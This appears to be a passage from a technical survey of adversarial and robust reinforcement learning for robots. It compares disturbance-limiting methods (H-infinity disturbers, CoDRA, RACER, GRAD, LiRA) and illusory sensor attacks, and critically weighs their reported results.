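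A solver can score well on that measure while missing nearly all the unsafe states. Teoh and colleagues also tested ISAACS, a learned safety game, which scored 0.928 although it marked only 0.37% of the states as unsafe, compared with 7.51% for the grid solution. The scores are consistent with measuring the overlap between safe regions, which cover more than 90% of the states, so missing the unsafe ones lowers the score only slightly. Teoh and colleagues' own method marked 7.82% as unsafe, which is close to the grid solution and slightly cautious.

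The grid solution has errors too. Teoh and colleagues started 100 games from states that the solution rated as barely safe and had both players follow it. The pursuer still made a capture in 10 of them. A computed boundary is therefore a good reference for a learned critic, but outcomes very close to it are uncertain.

These solvers can handle a complete quadrotor, which has 13 variables when four numbers describe its orientation. In a simulation with wind forces and torques, MADR's controller avoided a pillar in 98.9% of runs, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. Feng and colleagues went further towards verification, using a task where a quadrotor flies through a gate. They looked for a set of starting states from which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of runs would fail. Their method certified 3.65% of all states, while the two methods they compared it with certified none. In most of the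 other states, the drone was already bound to break a speed limit. The certificate is statistical, so it is weaker than a proof that no disturbance can cause a failure.

Two papers from November 2026 address the remaining errors. *ConDR* (2026) states that neural solvers recover the exact value function only as their error in the equation vanishes everywhere. It trains the network towards a solution that overestimates the unsafe set, so that mistakes are cautious ones. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found errors at the boundary of the safe set that comparing volumes can miss. They solved problems for a quadrotor with 13 variables and a network system with 40, but only for a controller with no disturbance, so their method cannot yet supply an adversary.

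A solver of this kind could compute HJARL's adversary for the full drone instead of its orientation alone. The game would have 16 variables, including the three extra ones that limit the torques' rate of change, far fewer than the 80 in the largest test by Feng and colleagues. But a quadrotor, unlike that test system, doesn't split into simple parts with a known solution.

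## Regulated adversaries: penalties on force and on unrecoverable states

HJARL raises its disturbance limits gradually during training, but the designer has to choose those limits in advance. Other methods keep a learned adversary like RARL's and change its reward or constraints so that its strength adjusts during training. Some penalise the adversary for the force it uses, and others restrict it where the robot could not recover. Two of these methods have produced controllers that work on real robots, but none requires a disturbance to have a physical cause.

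### The worst ratio of error to disturbance

Charging for force comes from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that judges a controller by its worst ratio of error to disturbance:

$$\lVert T \rVert_\infty = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\lVert z \rVert_2}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance over a whole run and $z$ is the error it causes, such as the distance from the intended position. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The H-infinity gain is the largest possible ratio of $\lVert z\rVert_2$ to $\lVert w\rVert_2$.

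Suppose a hovering drone behaves like a weight on a soft spring when pushed sideways. A steady push of 1 newton moves it 10 centimetres, and after a single shove it swings back and forth, each swing about a quarter smaller than the last. If the push alternates in time with the swings, the same 1 newton eventually moves the drone about a metre each way. The gain is therefore about 1 metre per newton, ten times the figure for a steady push. In this linear example, doubling the push doubles the error, so the adversary cannot raise the ratio of error to force by pushing harder. Real robots are not linear, and a walking robot that withstands 50 newtons may fall at 100, which makes the ratio jump.

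The gain also limits the harm from modelling errors, whose effects depend on what the robot does. If the gain is below $\eta$, the system stays stable under any such effect that turns the robot's error into force with a gain below $1/\eta$. For example, a drone whose gain is just under 1 metre per newton stays stable under a modelling error that acts like a force of up to 1 newton per metre of displacement.

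Finding the controller with the smallest gain is usually hard, so engineers choose an acceptable $\eta$ and look for a controller that satisfies

$$\int_0^\infty \big(\lVert z \rVert^2 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\big)\,dt < 0$$

against every disturbance. This is a zero-sum game in which the adversary pays a price of $\eta^2$ for each unit of squared force. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trained an adversary network with a similar charge, and *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applied a related two-player game to quadrotors.

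### A disturber for a four-legged robot

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, used this idea to train a walking controller. Their adversary, which they call the disturber, reads the robot's state and pushes its trunk in any direction with up to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. It tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_2^t \big(C(s_t) - \eta \lVert d(s_t) \rVert\big)\Big]$$

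where $d$ is the force, $\gamma_2$ a discount factor and $C$ the cost. The cost is the highest possible task reward minus the actual one, and it grows when the robot strays from its commanded speed, tilts or holds its body at the wrong height. In practice each update of the disturber counts only the cost and force of the current step. It therefore has no direct incentive to build up a sway over several steps.

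The controller trains with PPO under an additional constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta \lVert d(s_t) \rVert - C(s_t) + V^{c}(s_t) - V^{c}(s_{t+1})\big] > 0$$

Here $V^{c}$ is the cost expected from a state onwards, and the two $V^{c}$ terms give the controller credit for recovering. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 per newton and the disturber pushes with 50 newtons, which allows a cost of 0.5. A cost of 0.7 exceeds this allowance, but if the robot is steadying itself, so that its expected future cost falls from 6 to 5.5, the left-hand side is 0.3 and the step passes. Whenever the controller breaks the constraint, training gives the constraint more weight.

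The algorithm keeps resetting $\eta$ to a running average of observed cost divided by force, so the constraint tightens as the controller improves.

### What the theorem covers

Long and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds at every state the robot visits, the controller is "η-optimal", meaning that in the long run its accumulated cost is less than $\eta$ times the accumulated force. In the proof, the average of $V^{c}$ stops changing once the robot has settled into a regular pattern of states, so the two $V^{c}$ terms cancel and the average cost is less than $\eta$ times the average force.

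Training enforces the inequality only as an average over a batch of steps, so it does not establish the theorem's condition. A controller can satisfy the inequality on average and still violate it badly at a few states, for example when a push comes just as a foot slips on a stair. This hardly matters for the long-run average, because the same cancellation would work with averages over all the states the robot visits. But the average does not limit the damage from a single push.

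The theorem also covers only the disturber that is present, whereas the H-infinity gain covers every disturbance. No finite $\eta$ could cover every disturber here. A walking robot always makes small tracking errors, so the ratio of cost to force grows without limit as the disturber's force approaches zero.

### Random pushes, sudden pushes and fresh disturbers

Long and colleagues included controllers trained under random forces, a comparison that the RARL study left out. They trained four controllers: one with their full method, one without the constraint, one with the constraint but random forces, and a baseline with random forces alone. The limit on the random forces grew from 0 to 100 newtons during training. The team tested each controller 32 times on slopes, stairs and uneven ground.

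Under continuous random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method matched the baseline on slopes and did better on the other two terrains, although the baseline had trained with exactly these forces. The controller trained without the constraint failed immediately on every terrain, which is consistent with the instability others found in unrestrained adversarial training. After a half-second push of 150 newtons, the full method returned to the commanded speed more accurately than the others, especially on stairs and uneven ground.

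For a harder test, Long and colleagues froze the controllers and trained a new disturber against each one from scratch, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with their runner. The controller from the full method withstood its disturber many times, while the other three failed on their first encounter. This is the study's best evidence that the training made a controller harder to topple, though the new disturbers learned in the same way as the one it had trained with. Long and colleagues seem to have trained only one controller per method, so the results do not show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

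They also trained a robot to walk on its hind legs, with disturbances of up to 50 newtons. In tests with pushes of 100 to 150 newtons, it fell far less often than a robot trained with random forces.

In hardware tests, the controller walked a Unitree Aliengo robot over stairs, slopes, high platforms and a greased floor while people kicked it and pulled on its trunk and legs. A smaller robot, the Unitree A1, stayed up on its hind legs when people pushed it or heavy objects hit it. The project page for *Learning H-infinity Locomotion Control* shows robots being hit by 3 kg and 5 kg balls, and describes the real-robot evidence as qualitative. Nobody measured the forces or counted failures, and the only comparison was with the robot's built-in controller on the greased floor. Training also randomised friction, motor strength and delays, so the disturber explains only part of the robustness.

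The disturber passes more of the five tests of physical realisability than RARL's adversary does. People do push robots on the trunk with forces of this size, and because the disturber applies only one force, it cannot combine forces in an impossible way. But the force can still reverse direction from one control step to the next, and the disturber still reacts to the robot's exact state. The penalty on force discourages neither behaviour. For example, alternating 50-newton pushes to the left and right incur the same penalty as a steady 50-newton push.

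### Dividing cost by force

Lee and Lee wanted to avoid setting or adapting a price for force. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), has both players compete over the ratio itself:

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\big]}$$

The numerator is the accumulated cost and the denominator the accumulated squared force. A ratio is awkward to differentiate, so they take its logarithm, $\ln J_1 - \ln J_2$, which rises and falls with the ratio. Since the derivative of $\ln f$ is $f'/f$, the gradients for the controller's parameters $\theta$ and the adversary's parameters $\phi$ are

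$$\nabla_\theta \ln J = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1}, \qquad \nabla_\phi \ln J = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}$$

Each fraction is a proportional change. Making every push 1% stronger raises the accumulated squared force by about 2%, so the adversary should push harder only if doing so raises the cost by more than 2%.

The controller's gradient omits the dependence of $J_2$ on $\theta$, which arises because the adversary's force depends on the state and the controller influences the state. A controller that followed the full gradient could improve its ratio by steering into states where the adversary pushes harder. Omitting the term prevents this, so the controller is trained only to lower its cost.

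### An adversary that gains by shrinking

If the controller would incur some cost even with no disturbance, the adversary can always raise the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force by making its force small enough. Suppose the accumulated cost is $1 + w^2$, where the 1 is the undisturbed cost, and the accumulated squared force is $w^2$. The ratio is 2 at $w = 1$ but 5 at $w = 0.5$, and halving the force again raises it further. Classical H-infinity control avoids this problem by starting at rest with no error, so the undisturbed cost is zero.

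In the implementation, however, Lee and Lee add an offset $\varepsilon = 1$ to both denominators to keep the fractions stable, which amounts to using the ratio $(J_1 + 1)/(J_2 + 1)$. The table shows how the offset affects two examples. In the second, force does four times as much harm.

| Force $w$ | Cost $1 + w^2$: plain ratio | With offset | Cost $1 + 4w^2$: plain ratio | With offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
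| 0.1 | 101 | 1.99 | 104 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 4.25 | 3.6 |

The offset stops the ratio from growing without limit as the force approaches zero. The adversary still gains by reducing its force in the first example, but in the second it gains by increasing it. In general, if the cost is $c_0 + k w^2$, the adversary increases its force when $k$ is greater than $1 + c_0$ and reduces it when $k$ is smaller. The offset therefore penalises force, and its effect depends on the designer's units for cost and force.

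The published results suggest that CoDRA's training objective strongly favoured small adversarial forces. On a simulated double pendulum, the finished controller's cost is 0.08 with no force and 2.63 under a constant force of 4. Over a 200-step episode, that force has an accumulated square of about 1,390, so the ratio with the offset is $3.63/1{,}390$, or 0.0026, compared with 1.08 for no force. A well-timed force would do more harm than a constant one, but a force that caused a fall, which has a cost of 10, would exceed 1.08 only if its accumulated square were less than about 1% of the constant force's. This estimate is rough because training may not reach the adversary's best response and uses averages over stored states instead of whole episodes.

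Even if the adversary network's forces shrink almost to nothing, training still disturbs the pendulum, because the algorithm adds random exploration noise to every force. The noise does not remove the incentive to shrink the forces, since the ratio uses the network's output before the noise is added. CoDRA may therefore have trained its controllers partly on small random pushes.

### Results on two pendulums

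Lee and Lee compared CoDRA with six other methods over 20 training runs each. For the tests, they removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, CoDRA did best at every force. The table gives average costs, where lower is better. The force limit during training was 5.

| Test force on the upper link | CoDRA | Best other method |
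|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under CoDRA and in 54% to 100% under the main comparison methods. At a force of 6, it fell in 78% of episodes under CoDRA, and CoDRA's lead over RARL was marginal.

The other results are weaker. Averaged over all the changes in mass, CoDRA's lead over training with random forces was small enough to be due to chance. With a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary sometimes replaces the controller's action with its own. On a single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode, CoDRA's cost with no disturbance was 1.91, about three times that of RARL (0.59) and of training with no adversary (0.61). Both methods also had lower average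 costs than CoDRA under the largest force. Domain randomisation did better than CoDRA under the worst change in mass.

Lee and Lee conclude that CoDRA helps most where an unregulated adversary would do the most damage to training. Random pushes did not match CoDRA on the double pendulum, which suggests that the learned adversary contributes. But those pushes were strong, with a standard deviation of 3. If CoDRA's adversary had become gentle, the right comparison would be with gentle random pushes, which might have done equally well. Lee and Lee offer no formal guarantee on the ratio and leave one to future work.

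### Sparing a robot that is about to fall

A small force can still end an episode if it arrives when the robot is already off balance. RACER, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, addresses this by penalising the adversary for the robot's state. The adversary's reward is

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s)$$

where $r_p$ is the controller's reward and each $R_i$ measures one kind of risk. For a simulated two-legged walker, one term is $\max(0,\, 1.2 - h)$, where $h$ is the height of the torso. Wu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and the weights $\beta_i$ are learned.

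Suppose the walker earns 0.8 per step while running and 0.1 while lying down with its torso at a height of 0.2. An ordinary adversary gains 0.7 per step by knocking it over. If the height term has a weight of 1, RACER's adversary also loses 1.0 per step while the walker is down, so it does better by slowing the walker without knocking it over.

The penalty depends on the walker's posture and not on the force, so the adversary can gain by pushing a fallen walker back up. The forces are as free as in RARL. The task rewards running, which already gives the adversary a reason to slow the walker, and another term adds to this by counting any speed above 2 as a risk. The hand-set thresholds at least make the adversary easier to interpret, because an engineer can see which postures it has reason to avoid.

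Wu and colleagues tested the principle on the walker by comparing adversaries that become weaker when the robot is in trouble, adversaries that become stronger, and adversaries that ignore the risk. Weakening gave the highest and most consistent rewards, and strengthening badly destabilised training. They then trained new adversaries against the finished controllers on four tasks. The most informative comparison is between their method, RACER, and QARL, the method it builds on. QARL starts with an erratic adversary and gradually makes it more rational.

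| Task | RACER | QARL | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 300 ± 47 | 254 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper, standing | 190 ± 191 | 145 ± 196 | 153 ± 112 |
| Cheetah, running | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 | 268 ± 52 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 499 ± 0.3 | 498 ± 0.6 | 498 ± 1.2 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five training runs per method, any of its leads over QARL could be due to chance. Part of the improvement comes from a separate change that makes RACER's two critics agree more closely. All the tests were in simulation.

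### Leaving a share of the reward within reach

RACER needs someone to list the risky postures. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues instead estimate the risk from the reward itself. An attack $\xi$ is acceptable in state $s$ with action $a$ if the best controller adapted to it can still obtain

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

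Here $Q_{\text{normal}}$ is the highest total reward the agent can get with no attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest it can get under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, an acceptable attack leaves the agent able to get at least 68.

The method chooses the direction and size of each disturbance separately. A standard attack supplies the direction. A critic then estimates the future reward for 40 candidate sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and the method takes the largest acceptable size as a limit. It draws the size at random so that most disturbances stay below the limit but a few exceed it. Because the best controller is unknown during training, the estimates use a slowly updated copy of the current controller.

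The value of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the controller becomes. When the attacks come close to their limit, each action's value is about $\alpha$ times its normal value plus $1 - \alpha$ times its worst-case value. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the controller takes a detour that lowers the normal value by 10 only if it raises the worst-case value by more than $10 \times 0.6/0.4 = 15$. In the sensor-error tests on HalfCheetah, $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. The definition also covers forces and other changes to the physics, but Schott and colleagues left experiments on those for later.

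### Eighty minutes on a real quadruped

An adversary that is too strong can break a robot that learns on hardware. *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) reports that excessive disturbances during debugging tipped a four-legged robot over and damaged its frame. LiRA, short for light-robust adversary, uses no simulator. The robot learns a model of how it moves and plans its actions with that model. The adversary tries to make the robot's motion hard to predict rather than to make the robot fail.

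LiRA limits the adversary by comparing the predictions of two models, one that is given the disturbance and one that is not. If the second model's predictions are worse by more than a set tolerance, an automatically adjusted weight rises and pulls the adversary back towards mild random noise. On the robot, this weight depends on the state, so the adversary can be strong where predictions are accurate and weak where the robot is losing its balance.

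The robot's control software contains a model of a body that yields to pushes like a spring. The adversary fed virtual horizontal forces into that model, and the robot moved as if something had pushed it. The forces stayed close to mild noise for about the first 40 minutes of data, then grew. Kobayashi tested the controller at three stages with periodic virtual forces of about 30 and 150 newtons, the larger nearly equal to the robot's weight. The untrained controller failed both tests. After 40 minutes, the robot tried to resist the large force and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it stood firm against the small force and walked along with the large one. When a person pulled it in four directions, it walked with the pull and stayed upright.

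The pulling test matters most because a real pull acts on the body and changes the load on each foot, which a virtual force does not do directly. However, Kobayashi did not test another method on the robot. When training continued to 120 minutes of data, the weight adjusted too slowly to limit the disturbances, so they grew more aggressive and the robot fell more often.

### Gentle disturbances that nothing could cause

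These methods set limits according to what the controller can cope with, but physical realisability depends on where the robot will work. A penalty on force can even make an adversary less realistic. In the first section's drone example, a steady wind of 3 newtons added no energy to the drone's rocking, whereas a force of only 1 newton that always follows the drone's velocity would add about 0.64 watts. If the aim is to make the drone rock harder, an adversary penalised for squared force does more harm with the 1-newton force and incurs one ninth of the penalty. Of the two, only the steady wind could occur. The penalty favours efficient pushes, and the most efficient are often those that depend on information that wind cannot respond to.

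Rules that protect a struggling robot also raise the opposite problem, because they exclude disturbances that do occur. A robot that trips on a staircase is more likely to hit the next step, and a crowd doesn't stop jostling a robot that has begun to tip. RACER gives its adversary an incentive to ease off at these moments. Some real faults, such as a jammed motor, make the task impossible to complete, so a reward-preserving attack with a high $\alpha$ would normally exclude them. Leaving them out of training is reasonable if the controller could learn nothing from them, but the robot may still encounter them.

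A designer can set the two kinds of limit separately. Physical causes determine the disturbance set, including how fast each disturbance may change, and a method like those above controls how much of the set the adversary uses at each stage of training. In the final test, the adversary should be able to use the whole set without penalty.

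## Perturbations that must be consistent over time

An adversary limited only in the size of each disturbance can reverse a full-strength gust between two control cycles, as in the first section's drone example. Researchers have linked successive disturbances in two ways. One limits how much the disturbance can change from each step to the next. The other requires false sensor readings to form a history that the real system could have produced.

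### A limit on size and a limit on change

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, call a sequence of disturbances temporally coupled if it meets two limits. With $p_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, these are

$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\bar{\varepsilon} = 0.2$. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 satisfies the first limit but breaks the second, since each change has size 2. The fastest reversal that satisfies both is 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on down to −1, which takes ten steps. Once $\bar{\varepsilon}$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, the second limit has no effect, because two disturbances of size at most $\varepsilon$ cannot differ by more than that.

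Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar{\varepsilon}$ to a fifth of $\varepsilon$, as in this example. They chose this value because it made their attacks effective and did not derive it from a physical cause. The controller of the drone in the first section acts a hundred times a second, so the ten steps needed for a reversal last a tenth of a second. Wind cannot reverse nearly that fast. A reversal lasting one second would need $\bar{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon/50$.

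Limiting how quickly a perturbation can change also does little to stop an adversary from using information about the drone's motion. If the same drone rocks from side to side once every two seconds, an adversary that times its 3-newton force to the motion adds about 1.9 watts to the rocking when it can reverse the force instantly, and still adds about 1.2 watts when each reversal takes a full second.

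In the experiments, the adversary changes the controller's observations, its actions or both. No wind acts on the robots, although wind is the motivating example.

### Training against a growing population

The training method, game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense (GRAD), keeps a population of controllers and a population of adversaries:

1. Every controller plays every adversary, and a table records the average rewards.
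2. The program solves the table as a small zero-sum game. The solution gives each member of both populations a probability, such that neither side would gain by changing its own probabilities.
3. A new controller trains with PPO against fixed adversaries, drawn with those probabilities.
4. A new adversary trains in the same way against fixed controllers, subject to both limits.
5. Both newcomers join their populations, and the cycle repeats.

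The result is a mixture of controllers. Each new controller has to handle all the adversaries in the current mixture, so it cannot succeed by specialising against the latest one.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if runs have a fixed maximum length and the controller chooses from a finite list of actions. This is because these conditions allow only finitely many deterministic strategies, and each round before convergence must add a new one. The proof does not cover their experiments, where actions are continuous, and even with a finite list of actions the number of rounds could be very large.

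### How ordinary robust training fared

The tests used five simulated robots. The main comparison methods for false observations were PA-ATLA-PPO, which alternates between training a controller and an attacker, and WocaR-PPO, which estimates the worst-case reward without training an attacker. For each method, Liang and colleagues trained ten controllers, kept the one with median robustness and trained new attackers against it from scratch.

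The WocaR-PPO controller kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under temporally coupled ones. With coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the best comparison method. With attacks on the Humanoid's actions, GRAD led by 17% when the attacks were ordinary and by 40% when they were coupled. In a further test, the second limit applied to the average of the last ten disturbances, with these rewards:

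| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 ± 249 | 2256 ± 332 | 2869 ± 228 |
| Walker2d | 2137 ± 258 | 2619 ± 198 | 3134 ± 251 |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 ± 312 | 4228 ± 283 | 4439 ± 287 |
| Ant | 2689 ± 189 | 3229 ± 178 | 3617 ± 188 |
| Humanoid | 1573 ± 232 | 2017 ± 213 | 2736 ± 269 |

Part of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. It trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the methods that train in turns had 2 or 10 million. Liang and colleagues did not report a version of GRAD trained on ordinary attacks, so the benefit of training on coupled attacks is hard to separate from the benefit of using a population.

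When Liang and colleagues loosened the limit on how much perturbations could change between time steps, the attacks on WocaR-PPO did less harm. Loosening the limit still allows every sequence that was allowed before, so it cannot make the true worst case milder. The less restricted attackers must have missed more harmful sequences that were available to them, probably because they had more possibilities to search.

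### Growing limits and drifting parameters

Later studies changed the limit or moved it to another channel, and researchers also imposed smoothness on attacks against ANYmal, a real walking robot. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, work on controllers that must keep a safety cost low, for instance by staying out of a hazardous area. Their limit on change grows with the attack:

$$\bar{\varepsilon}_t = \bar{\varepsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert$$

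This limit can never shrink. If $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the limit starts at 0.2, it reaches 2 after 18 full-strength steps. The adversary can then reverse its perturbation in a single step.

On a task where a simulated ball runs between two boundaries, a controller trained against an ordinary attacker had no safety cost when undisturbed. Its cost was 4.6 under the attack it had trained on and 29.3 under the time-coupled attack, compared with 1.6 for a controller trained with TCRL. On two tasks with a simulated car, the difference between these two controllers was within the spread of the results. The attacker also seems to have been weak against TCRL, whose controllers earned more reward under attack than without it on all four tasks. On the attacker's own objective, which combines low reward with high cost, the attack scored worse on average than no attack.

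Zouitine and colleagues limited how fast physical parameters such as mass and friction can change. They included the current parameters $\psi$ in the state and let the adversary choose only a small change at each step, so that $\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L$. If the controller can observe $\psi$, the usual step-by-step computation of the value function provably converges. Real robots can seldom observe $\psi$, so the researchers also trained controllers that don't observe it.

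They scaled each parameter to the range 0 to 1 and set $L = 0.001$, so a parameter needs about 1,000 steps, a whole episode, to cross its range. The table shows average scores over five robots for controllers that could not observe $\psi$. A score of 0 matches TD3, a standard algorithm with no robust training, and 1 matches M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters with no limit on how fast they change.

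| Training | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 with limited change | 2.90 | 1.02 |
| RARL with limited change | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 |

Under slow drift, RARL's controllers performed no better than controllers trained without any robustness method, but limiting how much the perturbation could change over time during training fixed this. The test used the same $L$ as the training, which favoured the methods with limited change. Even so, RARL with limited change only matched domain randomisation. Under fixed parameters, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between training runs.

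Theory explains why the limit must apply over time. A disturbance set is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. A set of real payloads is not rectangular, because the same weight acts in every state. But according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), in two standard models where the adversary chooses anew at each step, a non-rectangular set gives it as much freedom as the larger rectangular set that ignores the link between states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that non-rectangular sets that still allow step-by-step solution "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". Zouitine and colleagues avoid this problem by enlarging the state.

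### False histories that obey the physics

The second kind of consistency comes from Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*. Their adversary replaces what the controller observes, and it tries to avoid detection by a controller that checks its observations against its experience. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the histories of observations and actions that the controller would experience with no attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under the attack $\nu$. The attack must satisfy

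$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \rho_\nu) \le \kappa$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. A perfect illusory attack changes observations, but the divergence between the distributions of the controller's history with and without the attack is zero, so no statistical test on that history can detect the attack better than guessing. The relaxed form allows a small divergence $\kappa$ so that the attack can do more harm.

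A one-step example shows how an attack can mislead a controller without changing how often the controller observes each state. The system starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the right action depends on the state. Always reporting the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the controller then observes A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. The perfect attack reports the wrong state every time in A and half the time in B. The controller still observes A a third of the time, and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

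For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks from symmetry. Suppose a pole on a cart starts with a slight lean to the left. The attack reports an equal lean to the right, which is an equally likely starting position. The controller moves the cart right, and a simulator computes how the imaginary pole would respond and supplies every later observation. The controller therefore observes a well-balanced pole while the real one falls to the left.

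The relaxed attacks were trained by reinforcement learning. In practice, the penalty was the squared distance between each false observation and the one the dynamics predict from the previous false observation and the controller's action. The penalty's weight rose whenever the attack exceeded the threshold.

### Detection by machine and by people

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the controllers an anomaly detector, trained on undisturbed runs and tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of them. The table gives the average reward, with the share of runs that the detector flagged in brackets. The ordinary attack is learned and has the same size limit as the relaxed attack, while the perfect attack has no size limit.

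| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Relaxed illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| Cart and pole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as undisturbed runs, as their definition implies. On Hopper, the perfect attacks did much less harm than the relaxed ones because they mirror the start instead of searching for the most harmful deception. The relaxed attack on HalfCheetah never triggered the detector, although 3.1% of undisturbed runs did. The histories it produced were apparently more regular than those of undisturbed runs, so a detector that also checked for unusual regularity might catch it.

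Ten graduate students also watched short clips of the pendulum and the cart-pole and marked those in which the system seemed to behave differently from an undisturbed introductory video. They marked 34% of undisturbed clips, 32% of clips with relaxed illusory attacks and more than 80% of those with ordinary attacks. This is weak evidence that people cannot detect illusory attacks, because the cart-pole clips lasted only ten frames and the students wrongly marked a third of the undisturbed clips. The students also saw only the falsified observations, and anyone watching the real cart would have seen the pole fall.

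### What the attacker must know and control

A perfect attack needs an exact model of the system and control of every reading that the controller could compare. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when the model is inexact. Their controller compares its value estimates with the rewards and next states it observes. The test is certain to detect an attack eventually, without false alarms, if and only if

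$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper bound on the error in the controller's value estimates, and $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift, over all states and actions, that the attacker's modelling errors cause in expected value. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the shift must be about four times the controller's error. The controller must therefore have more accurate information about the system than the attacker does. If the attacker models even one state-action pair exactly, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

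Illusory attacks were hard to extend to camera images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator conditioned on earlier frames. One version of the attack removes a pedestrian from a car's camera images. Another shows a coherent sequence of images in which the car has already passed the crossing. The attacks cut rewards by more than half in various environments. *CIVA* (2026) adapts the illusory attack to images by penalising distance from a predicted frame, and uses this version as a baseline.

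Sun and colleagues also distinguish between observations that are consistent with what the controller has already seen and observations that are close to the true state. The imagined drive is consistent with the controller's past observations but not close to the true state, so an independent sensor such as a wheel counter could expose it, unless the attacker also controls that sensor. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise conclude that software defences may not be enough and call for protecting the hardware and the whole system.

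### Smooth, consistent or caused

Neither kind of consistency implies the other. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor adds 2 degrees to every reading of a pole's angle. The error never changes, so it satisfies any limit on change. But when the actual pole is upright and still, the controller observes an unsupported pole remaining at rest with a 2-degree lean, which is impossible under gravity. Physical realisability is a third property, and the table compares all three.

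| Disturbance | Changes slowly? | Observations fit the normal dynamics? | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2-degree error in an angle | Yes | No | Poor calibration |
| Reading that drops to zero | No | No | Loose cable |
| Mirrored history of a cart and pole | Mostly | Yes | Intruder who controls all the readings |
| Leg that gains 75 times its mass in one episode | Yes | No | None in ordinary use |
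| Parcel dropped on a robot's back | No | No | A person |

The heavy-leg example comes from tests by Zouitine and colleagues, where one of the Ant's legs normally has a mass of 0.04 but may drift up to 3.0. The drift is smooth, but no physical process would make a leg gain mass like that.

Whether the mirrored history could occur depends on how the readings reach the controller. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an attacker hijacks a warehouse robot's indoor positioning signal and adds a slowly growing offset until the robot drives into a hazardous area. This is a plausible threat for a robot that gets its position over a network. An ordinary sensor fault would not produce it, because the errors from a fault are not chosen to steer the robot towards danger.

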